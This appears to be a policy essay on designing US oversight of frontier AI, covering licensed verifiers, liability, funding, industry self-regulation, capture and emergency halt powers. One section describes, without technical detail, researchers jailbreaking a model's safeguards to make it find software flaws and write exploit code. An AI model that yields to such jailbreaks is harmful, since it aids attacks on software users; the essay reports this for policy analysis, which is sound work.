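Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation, even if no catastrophe has occurred. The IVO can keep its licence only if it shows that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make those corrections.

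This rule gives an IVO a strong reason to look hard and write down what it finds, which counters its wish to please the client. But it could also punish an IVO for reporting its own mistakes. Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards in March, discovers in May that it missed a serious flaw and reports this within the required seven days. The developer repairs the flaw at once. The safeguards were inadequate from March to May because of the IVO's mistake, and the developer ignored no recommendation, so on a literal reading the IVO must lose its licence. An IVO facing that penalty would be tempted to say nothing. Congress could fix this by sparing an IVO that promptly corrects its own error, unless the error was reckless or part of a pattern.

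The threat of revocation may also be hard to carry out. If only two IVOs held licences, revoking one could leave several developers without an assessor, so an official might be reluctant to make the finding that triggers revocation. Accounting has the same problem. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of dominant firms from five to four, which made losing another harder to accept.

### The liability shield

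The FRONTIER Act protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, a term the bill borrows from a law that shields makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Broadly, it means that the IVO acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, without justification and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk. Victims must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also can't demand documents from the IVO until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

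The argument for a shield is that a single catastrophe could do billions of dollars in damage, while an assessor might have a few dozen employees and little money. One lawsuit could destroy it even if it won. Without protection, careful organisations might refuse the work or hedge all their findings. Rating agencies reacted similarly in 2010, when Congress exposed them to greater liability for ratings in securities filings and they refused to let issuers use their ratings there. Sales of some asset-backed securities stalled until SEC staff waived the requirement to include ratings. With a shield for the IVO, victims could still sue the developer, which has more money and more control over the model.

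The bill's shield goes well beyond what this argument supports. Suppose an IVO knowingly hides a flaw, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that does $5 billion in damage but injures nobody. The affected businesses could not sue the IVO, because the exception covers only death and serious injury. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misstatements, but its fines for breaches of the assessment rules apply to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence and might face prosecution under general federal law.

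The bill would also shield careless IVOs from lawsuits, and carelessness is more likely than malice. Brundage and colleagues favour protection for auditors that depends on following established best practice and leaves no gap in liability. The bill's protection depends mainly on holding a licence at the time of the assessment. An IVO with $20 million in assets can't pay a $10 billion judgment, so unlimited liability would add little deterrence, but the IVO could insure against a limited claim. Germany caps what auditors of listed companies owe for ordinary negligence at €16 million. A similar cap, combined with compulsory insurance and full liability for deliberate deception, would keep small assessors in business and give insurers a reason to check their work.

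### Who should pay

Frontier evaluators rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none yet, because there is little evidence on how they perform. Gujarat is one of the few places that have tested an alternative.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, at a negotiated fee | Needs no new institution | The developer can reward leniency with the next contract |
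| The developer, at a fixed fee to an assigned auditor | Ends shopping for auditors | Side payments remain possible without back-checks |
| A central fund, financed by a levy on developers | Separates the auditor's income from any one client | Whoever runs the fund gains power over auditors |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate risk | They care only about losses they cover |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the model is safe | Each would rather let the others pay |
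| Donors | No fee depends on the result | Money may run out, and donors may have interests in AI companies |

Insurers look like good candidates to pay for audits because they want accurate estimates of risk, but in a catastrophe they only need to estimate losses up to the policy limit. An insurer that has promised to pay at most $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to study the difference. Some insurers are also trying to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them with no reason to pay for an audit.

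A levy fits the largest developers better. If five of them each paid $5 million a year (an invented figure), the fund would have $25 million a year. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold, $10 billion over 36 months, would pay about 0.15% of its yearly AI spending. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, and Congress could extend it.

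Central payment would do little if developers still chose their auditors, since the fund would pay whichever auditor they found most agreeable. The Under Secretary could assign IVOs at random if enough were qualified. Otherwise, the Under Secretary could appoint one for a fixed term and have a second team repeat part of its work. The bill's power to order assessments that "reproduce or validate" earlier findings would allow such checks, but using it only after something looked wrong would lose the deterrent effect that random back-checks had in Gujarat. A public schedule that gave every IVO a one-in-five chance of a repeat assessment would preserve that effect.

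## Government agency, licensed verifier or industry body

Gujarat could assign auditors at random because a state regulator ran the system. No American institution has that role for frontier AI. Proposals to create one differ on whether it should be a government agency, a group of private verifiers licensed by the government, or an industry body under federal supervision. The leading developers have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The table compares the Accord with the main proposal for each of the other forms.

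| Form | Who writes the rules | Who checks developers | Who pays | Who is in charge | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The agency | Its own examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Government; developers pay for any private verifiers through a public fund | Federal officials; no board specified | Courts; Congress, which must renew the law after nine years |
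| Licensing agency | The agency, with an expert board setting thresholds | The agency | Developers, through fees | Commissioners from both parties, confirmed by the Senate | Congress and, presumably, the courts |
| Licensed verifiers | Developers, subject to federal minimum requirements | IVOs and compliance auditors | Developers | Each verifier's own management | The Under Secretary; courts |
| Supervised industry body | The body, subject to federal approval | The body's staff | Computing providers, who pass on the cost | A board with an independent majority | The supervising agency; courts |
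| White House Accord | The companies | Internal teams and auditors the companies hire | The companies | A committee of each company's board | Nobody |

### A public agency with its own examiners

The fullest plan for direct public oversight is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for them. The regulator could change the technical requirements as safety research advanced, but could never reduce the level of protection.

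ARI would have government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the outset, including for models used only in-house. The plan is based on the Federal Reserve, which has standing teams that supervise the largest banks. Testing and inspection catch different failures. A test may show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection may show that the company never ran the test.

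Private verifiers (IVOs) would begin examining developers only after an official certified that enough verifiers existed. At first, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would both examine the developer in each area of risk. Later, two IVOs could do this work, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. If the developer's chosen IVO approved the cybersecurity safeguards but the government's found serious gaps, the regulator would investigate why. An IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The government would still conduct some of the examinations in every area, and it alone would judge whether a framework is adequate.

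The main objection to a government agency is that government is too slow and can't hire the right people. Thomas accepts that Congress could let an agency pay market salaries, charge the industry for its work and write rules quickly. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator all these advantages, while it has repeatedly given them to industry bodies. He has a point about the combination, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, already sets its own pay scales and is funded by fees from those banks. In response to the objection, ARI proposes using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

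ARI is less clear about where the examiners' budget would come from. CAISSI's $10 million a year would buy at most ten moderate-assurance audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, even if it spent nothing on its other work.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new agency whose remit also includes competition and data protection. They are right that rules for a few frontier companies would leave older problems with search engines, cloud computing and data brokers untouched. But an agency with so many duties could neglect frontier safety, much as New York City's consumer department neglected hiring algorithms.

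### Licensing development

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to require government approval before training begins, because a dangerous model could escape or be stolen before anyone examines it. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which predates CAISSI's two name changes, proposes making the centre an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. The president would nominate its commissioners for staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority.

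The agency would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Data centres would need another if they can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and firms would need the third to build applications on a licensed model. The agency would also ban some capabilities, including intelligence beyond human level in general tasks.

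The data centre threshold is low. At the useful speed assumed in the earlier chip calculation, 250 chips would reach it, and they would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the licence would cover many sites that could not train a regulated model on their own in any practical time. But developers would find it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among small sites.

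Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a related plan on 1 October. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. Smaller companies would get one from a new authority funded by charter fees, and all charters would need reapproval every ten years. The plan is a framework, not yet a bill. A vote in Congress on each large company would be more public than an agency's decision, but it would also give those companies a reason to lobby legislators.

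Critics of licensing object that an official who fears blame for an accident may refuse useful models along with dangerous ones, and that companies with licences benefit when newcomers have to wait. Supporters can reply that the United States has already had licensing without rules. In June, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Supporters can argue that published criteria would be fairer and easier to plan around. This argument supports licensing a model's release more strongly than licensing its training, because before training nobody knows much about what the model will do.

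### Private verifiers with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would leave private organisations to do most of the examining. Supporters of this approach argue that the expertise already exists outside government, that competing verifiers would develop better tests, and that revoking a bad verifier's licence is easier than reforming a bad agency. OpenAI backs the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Anthropic has drafted its own bill, in which independent evaluators would work under the Commerce Department and developers might pay them.

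The strongest argument against relying on independent verification organisations (IVOs) is that no healthy market for them exists, and nobody knows whether one will develop. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that the government must therefore provide the checks at first and always be able to act when private verifiers fail. Miranda Bogen of CDT, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools.

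The bill's supporters can answer that the Under Secretary would receive each IVO's findings at the same time as the developer and could order further assessments. The government could then catch a lenient IVO, provided someone on its staff can recognise a lenient report. The bill also lets IVOs judge adequacy, a decision ARI would keep with the government. ARI has the better argument here, because that judgement is partly political.

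### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the usual model for an AI industry body. It is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 US securities firms and is itself supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most firms that buy and sell securities for the public must join FINRA, and their fees fund it.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, the board approves it, and the SEC publishes it for comment before deciding whether it takes effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules without FINRA's consent. FINRA's examiners inspect member firms, and FINRA can fine, suspend or ban those that break the rules. A broker who contests a fine can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has a chance to review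 the decision. An AI body with the power to shut a developer out of the market would face the same legal problem.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one. The public majority is thin enough that one public governor siding with the industry would tie the vote at 11, and two would give the industry a 12 to 10 win.

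Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call a related danger "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest that gradually move the board away from public priorities. The board can still meet its membership rules while its majority becomes less independent.

FINRA's record includes serious failures. A review commissioned by its own board found that between 2003 and 2005 its predecessor received warnings from at least five sources about possible fraud by the financier Allen Stanford. His scheme continued until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars. The SEC, a government agency, did no better. Its inspector general found that its staff in Fort Worth had suspected a fraud since 1997.

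### A FINRA for AI

Google proposed an AI version of FINRA, called a "FARO", in June 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a similar body to be operating by the end of the year. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea.

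The administration also considered an independent regulator with industry input that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal, which went to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles for review. The White House has announced no decision, and President Trump has since ruled out federal AI regulation.

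Supporters say that the industry could write better rules faster than a government agency, because it has the experts and the money. Thomas gives the most detailed account of how to stop it from writing rules that mainly serve itself. He would change FINRA's design in several ways:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, which would also protect them from the president.
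- The supervisor would be a new agency in the Commerce Department, built from CAISSI's testing staff. It could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate.
- The body would collect a levy from computing providers instead of fees from developers, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.
- Developers would appoint licensed safety officers, who would form a committee with a direct line to the board.

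Thomas's method for choosing independent governors is less convincing. Each candidate would need a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. On a board with eight independent and five industry seats, three industry governors could block any candidate. A scientist who had criticised every leading developer might never get a seat, and the supervisor could veto candidates but not appoint one. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but industry governors could be allowed to comment on candidates without being able to block them.

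The levy money is also less independent of developers than it seems, because Google both sells computing and trains frontier models. Capping any one provider's share of the levy would help.

An AI body might also have only half a dozen members, some with shares in each other, whereas FINRA has thousands and can discipline one without much effect on its income or board. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, is a more encouraging precedent for a body with few members. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that its inspections improved safety because an accident at one plant threatened the whole industry, and because a public regulator stood behind it. AI developers also face some risk from each other's accidents. But most nuclear operators served separate territories, whereas AI developers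 compete for the same customers and have more to gain from moving first.

An AI body would also hold information of a kind that FINRA never holds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that its findings could be national security secrets and that its access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make it a major target for spies. They would separate three jobs that a single industry body would combine. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models.

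Steele (2026) allows self-regulatory organisations a narrow role, but not as a substitute for public oversight. Thomas partly answers this concern, because the supervisor he proposes could write and enforce rules directly. That threat works only if the supervisor has enough staff to carry it out, so an industry body doesn't remove the need for a competent agency.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent board committee to oversee those teams, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president promoted the administration's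 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them that day.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the defence under secretary for research and the head of the federal personnel office. Nothing published at that point gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. But the task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

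| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; "aim" to hold a first compliance review by the board committee |

Speed is the best argument for the Accord. If the companies keep to these dates, all six will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, will have one too, although its chip revenue alone would not bring it under the frontier laws.

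A company can miss a date or leave the Accord without a legal penalty. The audit standard is also weak. Auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). If a developer deliberately gives an agent broad access to its internal systems and the agent uses that access as planned, an auditor could find that the agent works as intended without asking whether the access was wise.

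Defenders can say that public promises have some legal force even when the agreement has none. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving customers, and it counts breaking a promise to them as deception. In 2011, for example, it charged Facebook with deceiving users by failing to keep its privacy promises. A developer that told customers it would have an outside audit and never commissioned one would therefore risk an FTC lawsuit. But the FTC would have to choose to bring the case and show that the promise was likely to influence customers.

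### Capture and its routes

An overseer is captured when the industry's influence repeatedly moves its decisions away from the public interest and toward the interests of the companies it oversees. A lenient decision doesn't prove capture, because the overseer may have good reasons for agreeing with a company. Any of the forms of oversight above can be captured, even without bribery or bad faith.

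A developer can influence its overseer through information or money. If an agency has only the developer's test results, even honest officials will tend to reach the developer's conclusions. An overseer may also depend on audit fees from the developer, or on a budget that the developer's allies in Congress can cut.

Personnel is a third route to industry influence, but the evidence is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A 2015 study of SEC lawyers by deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite, with those who later joined private law firms tending to enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. A ban on ever working for a developer could therefore drive away good examiners without making the rest much tougher. Waiting periods and a second examiner are more proportionate.

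An industry can also capture an overseer by getting it to adopt strict rules that shut out competitors. A September CDT paper calls these "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. If an industry body required every member to run its own secure test centre at $100 million a year, costs would rise by 0.5% for a developer that spends $20 billion a year, but by 25% for one that spends $400 million. The rule might still improve safety, which makes this kind of capture hard to detect. A supervisor could reject the rule if a shared centre would give the same protection for less money.

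Thomas expects competition to help enforcement because developers want their rivals examined. The same motive gives them a reason to support rules that hurt rivals more than themselves, so the supervisor would need to check how each rule affects smaller developers.

Direct evidence on regulatory capture in AI is limited. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen identified agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider) as a channel for industry influence. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The study counts what a small group of experts mentioned, so it can't show how often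 capture happens. But agenda-setting is consistent with later events. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal legislation in June 2026, and the argument over an AI version of FINRA grew out of Google's.

Public agencies can also be soft on those they oversee. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, compared federal and state examiners in the United States, who take turns inspecting many of the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State officials seemed to worry more about the local economy, and differences in resources also played a part. California has a similar reason to be gentle with its AI companies. The study supports ARI's plan to compare two examiners of the same developer, since the difference in leniency was visible only because both teams inspected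 the same banks.

### The test of delegation at Boeing

The best-known case of a public overseer delegating too much comes from American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do part of the certification of their own aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work on the FAA's behalf, though Boeing paid and managed them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

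The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first presented it to the FAA as a system for rare high-speed manoeuvres, able to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Each activation relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

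Boeing captured the FAA mainly through information. It admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that its employees had deceived the agency about the software. Personnel and money also mattered, because the people certifying the aircraft depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

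The case doesn't show that all delegation is unsafe. The FAA had delegated work for decades while American air travel became extremely safe. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the system was effective and worth keeping. Taking all the work back would also have required thousands of engineers the FAA didn't have.

An IVO or an industry body would avoid Boeing's most obvious conflict of interest, since its examiners would not be the developer's employees. But it could still lack the information it needs, as happened in the Boeing case. Suppose an IVO approves an agent that can only read files, and the developer later lets it run programs on outside computers. The FRONTIER Act would require the IVO to report that its earlier finding no longer holds, but the IVO can't know this unless someone tells it about the change. Requiring developers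 to notify both the IVO and the government before they expand a model's permissions would address the problem more directly.

Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated staff in 2020, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. Although the FAA had the legal power to look more closely, its head, Mike Whitaker, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off, with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections.

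Government examiners therefore need to do some of the work themselves routinely, whichever form Congress chooses. Of the delegated designs, only ARI's blueprint guarantees this, by reserving a permanent share of examinations for the government. The FRONTIER Act could do the same if it required federal testers to repeat part of every IVO's work and funded CAISSI to do it.

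## What the body can do after a bad finding

An examiner who finds that a developer's safeguards don't work still has to get the developer to fix them. Broadband Breakfast reports that Miranda Bogen of CDT doubts testing alone can achieve this, and that she points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

The Gujarat experiment partly supports her, since pollution fell mostly at the plants whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator. But OpenAI says it fixed flaws that outside evaluators found in its safeguards, although they had no power to require this. A finding alone is probably enough when the repair is easy, but less likely to be enough when the repair would delay a flagship model.

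An overseer can respond to a bad finding by publishing it, demanding a correction, imposing a fine, or restricting or halting the model. Publication warns customers but doesn't protect people who never use the model. A demand for correction sets a required result and a deadline, and a fine makes delay expensive. Only a restriction or halt can remove the danger at once, but it also cuts off people who use the model for legitimate work. Thomas suggests that an industry body take milder steps, such as requiring extra tests for a borderline model or monitoring a repeat offender more closely, while the supervising agency handles suspensions and large fines. An overseer needs the milder steps because it will seldom halt a model over a late report or a badly run test.

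### Fines and market restrictions

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, a very large developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing an IVO access or failing to answer its recommendations. Inadequate safeguards are not themselves a listed violation, so a developer that replied on time but declined to change anything might owe nothing unless regulations required the correction.

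The European Commission can impose larger fines, up to 3% of global turnover. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day. The maximum European fine would be $900 million, and a single violation under the American bill would have to continue for 900 days to draw the same penalty. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which this developer earns in less than 20 minutes. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

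Neither state law lets officials halt a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

The Commission's powers go further. Besides having a model restricted or recalled, it can require a provider to meet its legal duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may first negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. It doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so it can act earlier than the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act.

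By early November the Commission had not publicly used any of these powers against a frontier developer. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code of practice, and has told them they can count on "increased trust". That makes enforcement more predictable, but a signatory with good paperwork could receive less scrutiny than its models warrant.

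### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

If an IVO concludes that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would require the IVO to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral against developers in any tier. An order could be narrow, for example barring one group of users or applying only until the developer installs a particular safeguard.

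The Secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. In the example below, the IVO reaches its conclusion on 26 February.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO's deadline for telling the Secretary, who issues a provisional order the same day |
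| 4 March | The Secretary's deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 11 March | The developer's deadline for requesting a hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary's deadline for deciding the case, if the developer asked on the last day |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order, with written findings |
| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed, after 45 days |
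| 13 July | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The developer could then challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

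The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, which is at most 45 days, and only after deciding any case the developer has brought. If the developer requests a hearing on the last day allowed, the Secretary has five days to spare. If the decision came on 16 April, the provisional order would already have lapsed, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. Letting the provisional order continue until a week after a late decision, with a firm outer limit, would keep a dangerous model under the order when the department is slow.

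The developer's protections have gaps too. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never decide whether it had been justified. The bill also requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Secrecy makes sense while an attacker could still exploit the flaw, but the Secretary should have to publish the order and its reasons once the developer has fixed the flaw.

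Another clause makes this procedure the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, can halt or limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law to do this unless that law expressly referred to the emergency section. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause is meant to stop officials from avoiding the hearing and the time limits, but it applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of their reason for acting.

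### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the federal government restricted two developers' models without any such procedure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

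Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that all of those it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security noted at the time, so outsiders had no official account to compare with the company's.

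Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce has often sent to tell companies they need a licence to export chips to China. Whether an AI company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt is unsettled, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review.

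Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic made these promises voluntarily or had to make them to get the models back.

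The White House treated OpenAI less formally. In late June two of its offices asked the company to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. According to a source quoted by Hiru News, the administration and OpenAI considered the model "on par" with Mythos. That was a judgement about its capabilities, and no official publicly identified a flaw in its safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

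OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, about two weeks after the request. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied having given OpenAI clearance, saying the company had never needed it. OpenAI therefore had no formal decision to appeal.

### What a standing procedure would have changed

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to state a basis for the Fable 5 order, notify Congress within three days and show Anthropic his evidence at a hearing if it asked for one. He would also normally have had to let Anthropic try to fix the problem first, so the company might have trained its new filter while customers kept using the model. If Anthropic's account is right, the evidence would not have justified an order, because a few minor software flaws that other models can also find don't suggest more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the bill would not guarantee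 a shorter interruption, since a provisional order could last two and a half times as long as the Fable 5 restrictions did.

The clause on exclusive authority might not have stopped Lutnick either. His letter cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. His statement withdrawing the controls referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A court might treat diversion, in which a technology reaches people who should not have it, as a different ground from imminent catastrophe. Congress could close the gap by requiring written reasons, a hearing and a time limit for any export order that cuts off a model already on sale.

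The clause would have changed even less for OpenAI. It covers any federal action with the purpose or effect of limiting a release, which could include a request. But making a request legally unenforceable does little if the company agrees to it anyway. A developer that wants government contracts and goodwill is also unlikely to sue. Requiring officials to publish such requests within a week would do more to discourage improper ones.

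Both restrictions mainly limited who outside the companies could use the models. Limiting GPT-5.6 to approved customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach in July, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests and mostly involved an unreleased research model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered internal use, if the Secretary had known about the danger in time and the danger had met the bill's high threshold.

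### Halting a safe model or passing a dangerous one

An official who has to decide on incomplete evidence can make two errors: halting a safe model or passing a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the cost of halting it if it is safe, and D the damage a halt would prevent if it is dangerous. On average, halting is the cheaper choice when

p × D > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (H + D)

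Suppose a 45-day halt would cost $2 billion and prevent $200 billion in damage if the model is dangerous (both figures are invented). The official should halt the model if the probability of danger is above 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. At the same daily rate, a five-day pause would cost about $220 million, which lowers the threshold to roughly 0.1%. Evidence too weak to justify a long pause can therefore justify a short one. This supports the bill's two-stage design but also suggests that 45 days is too long for the first stage.

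If attackers could still do 95% of the damage with other models, a halt would prevent only $10 billion of it, and the threshold would rise to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the Fable 5 jailbreak is close to this case.

On the day of the order, Anthropic made a related argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling every model with a narrow one would stop almost all new releases. The argument is sound for narrow jailbreaks, because if every model has them, finding one in Fable 5 is little evidence that it is unusually dangerous.

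Officials need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion would have required Commerce to compare Fable 5 with other models before acting. Government testers should assign the scores, because developers benefit from low ones.

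### Reviews with a deadline

Reviewing a model before release avoids the disruption of withdrawing it from people who already depend on it. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI, once it has enough staff and expertise, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that such a review would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out.

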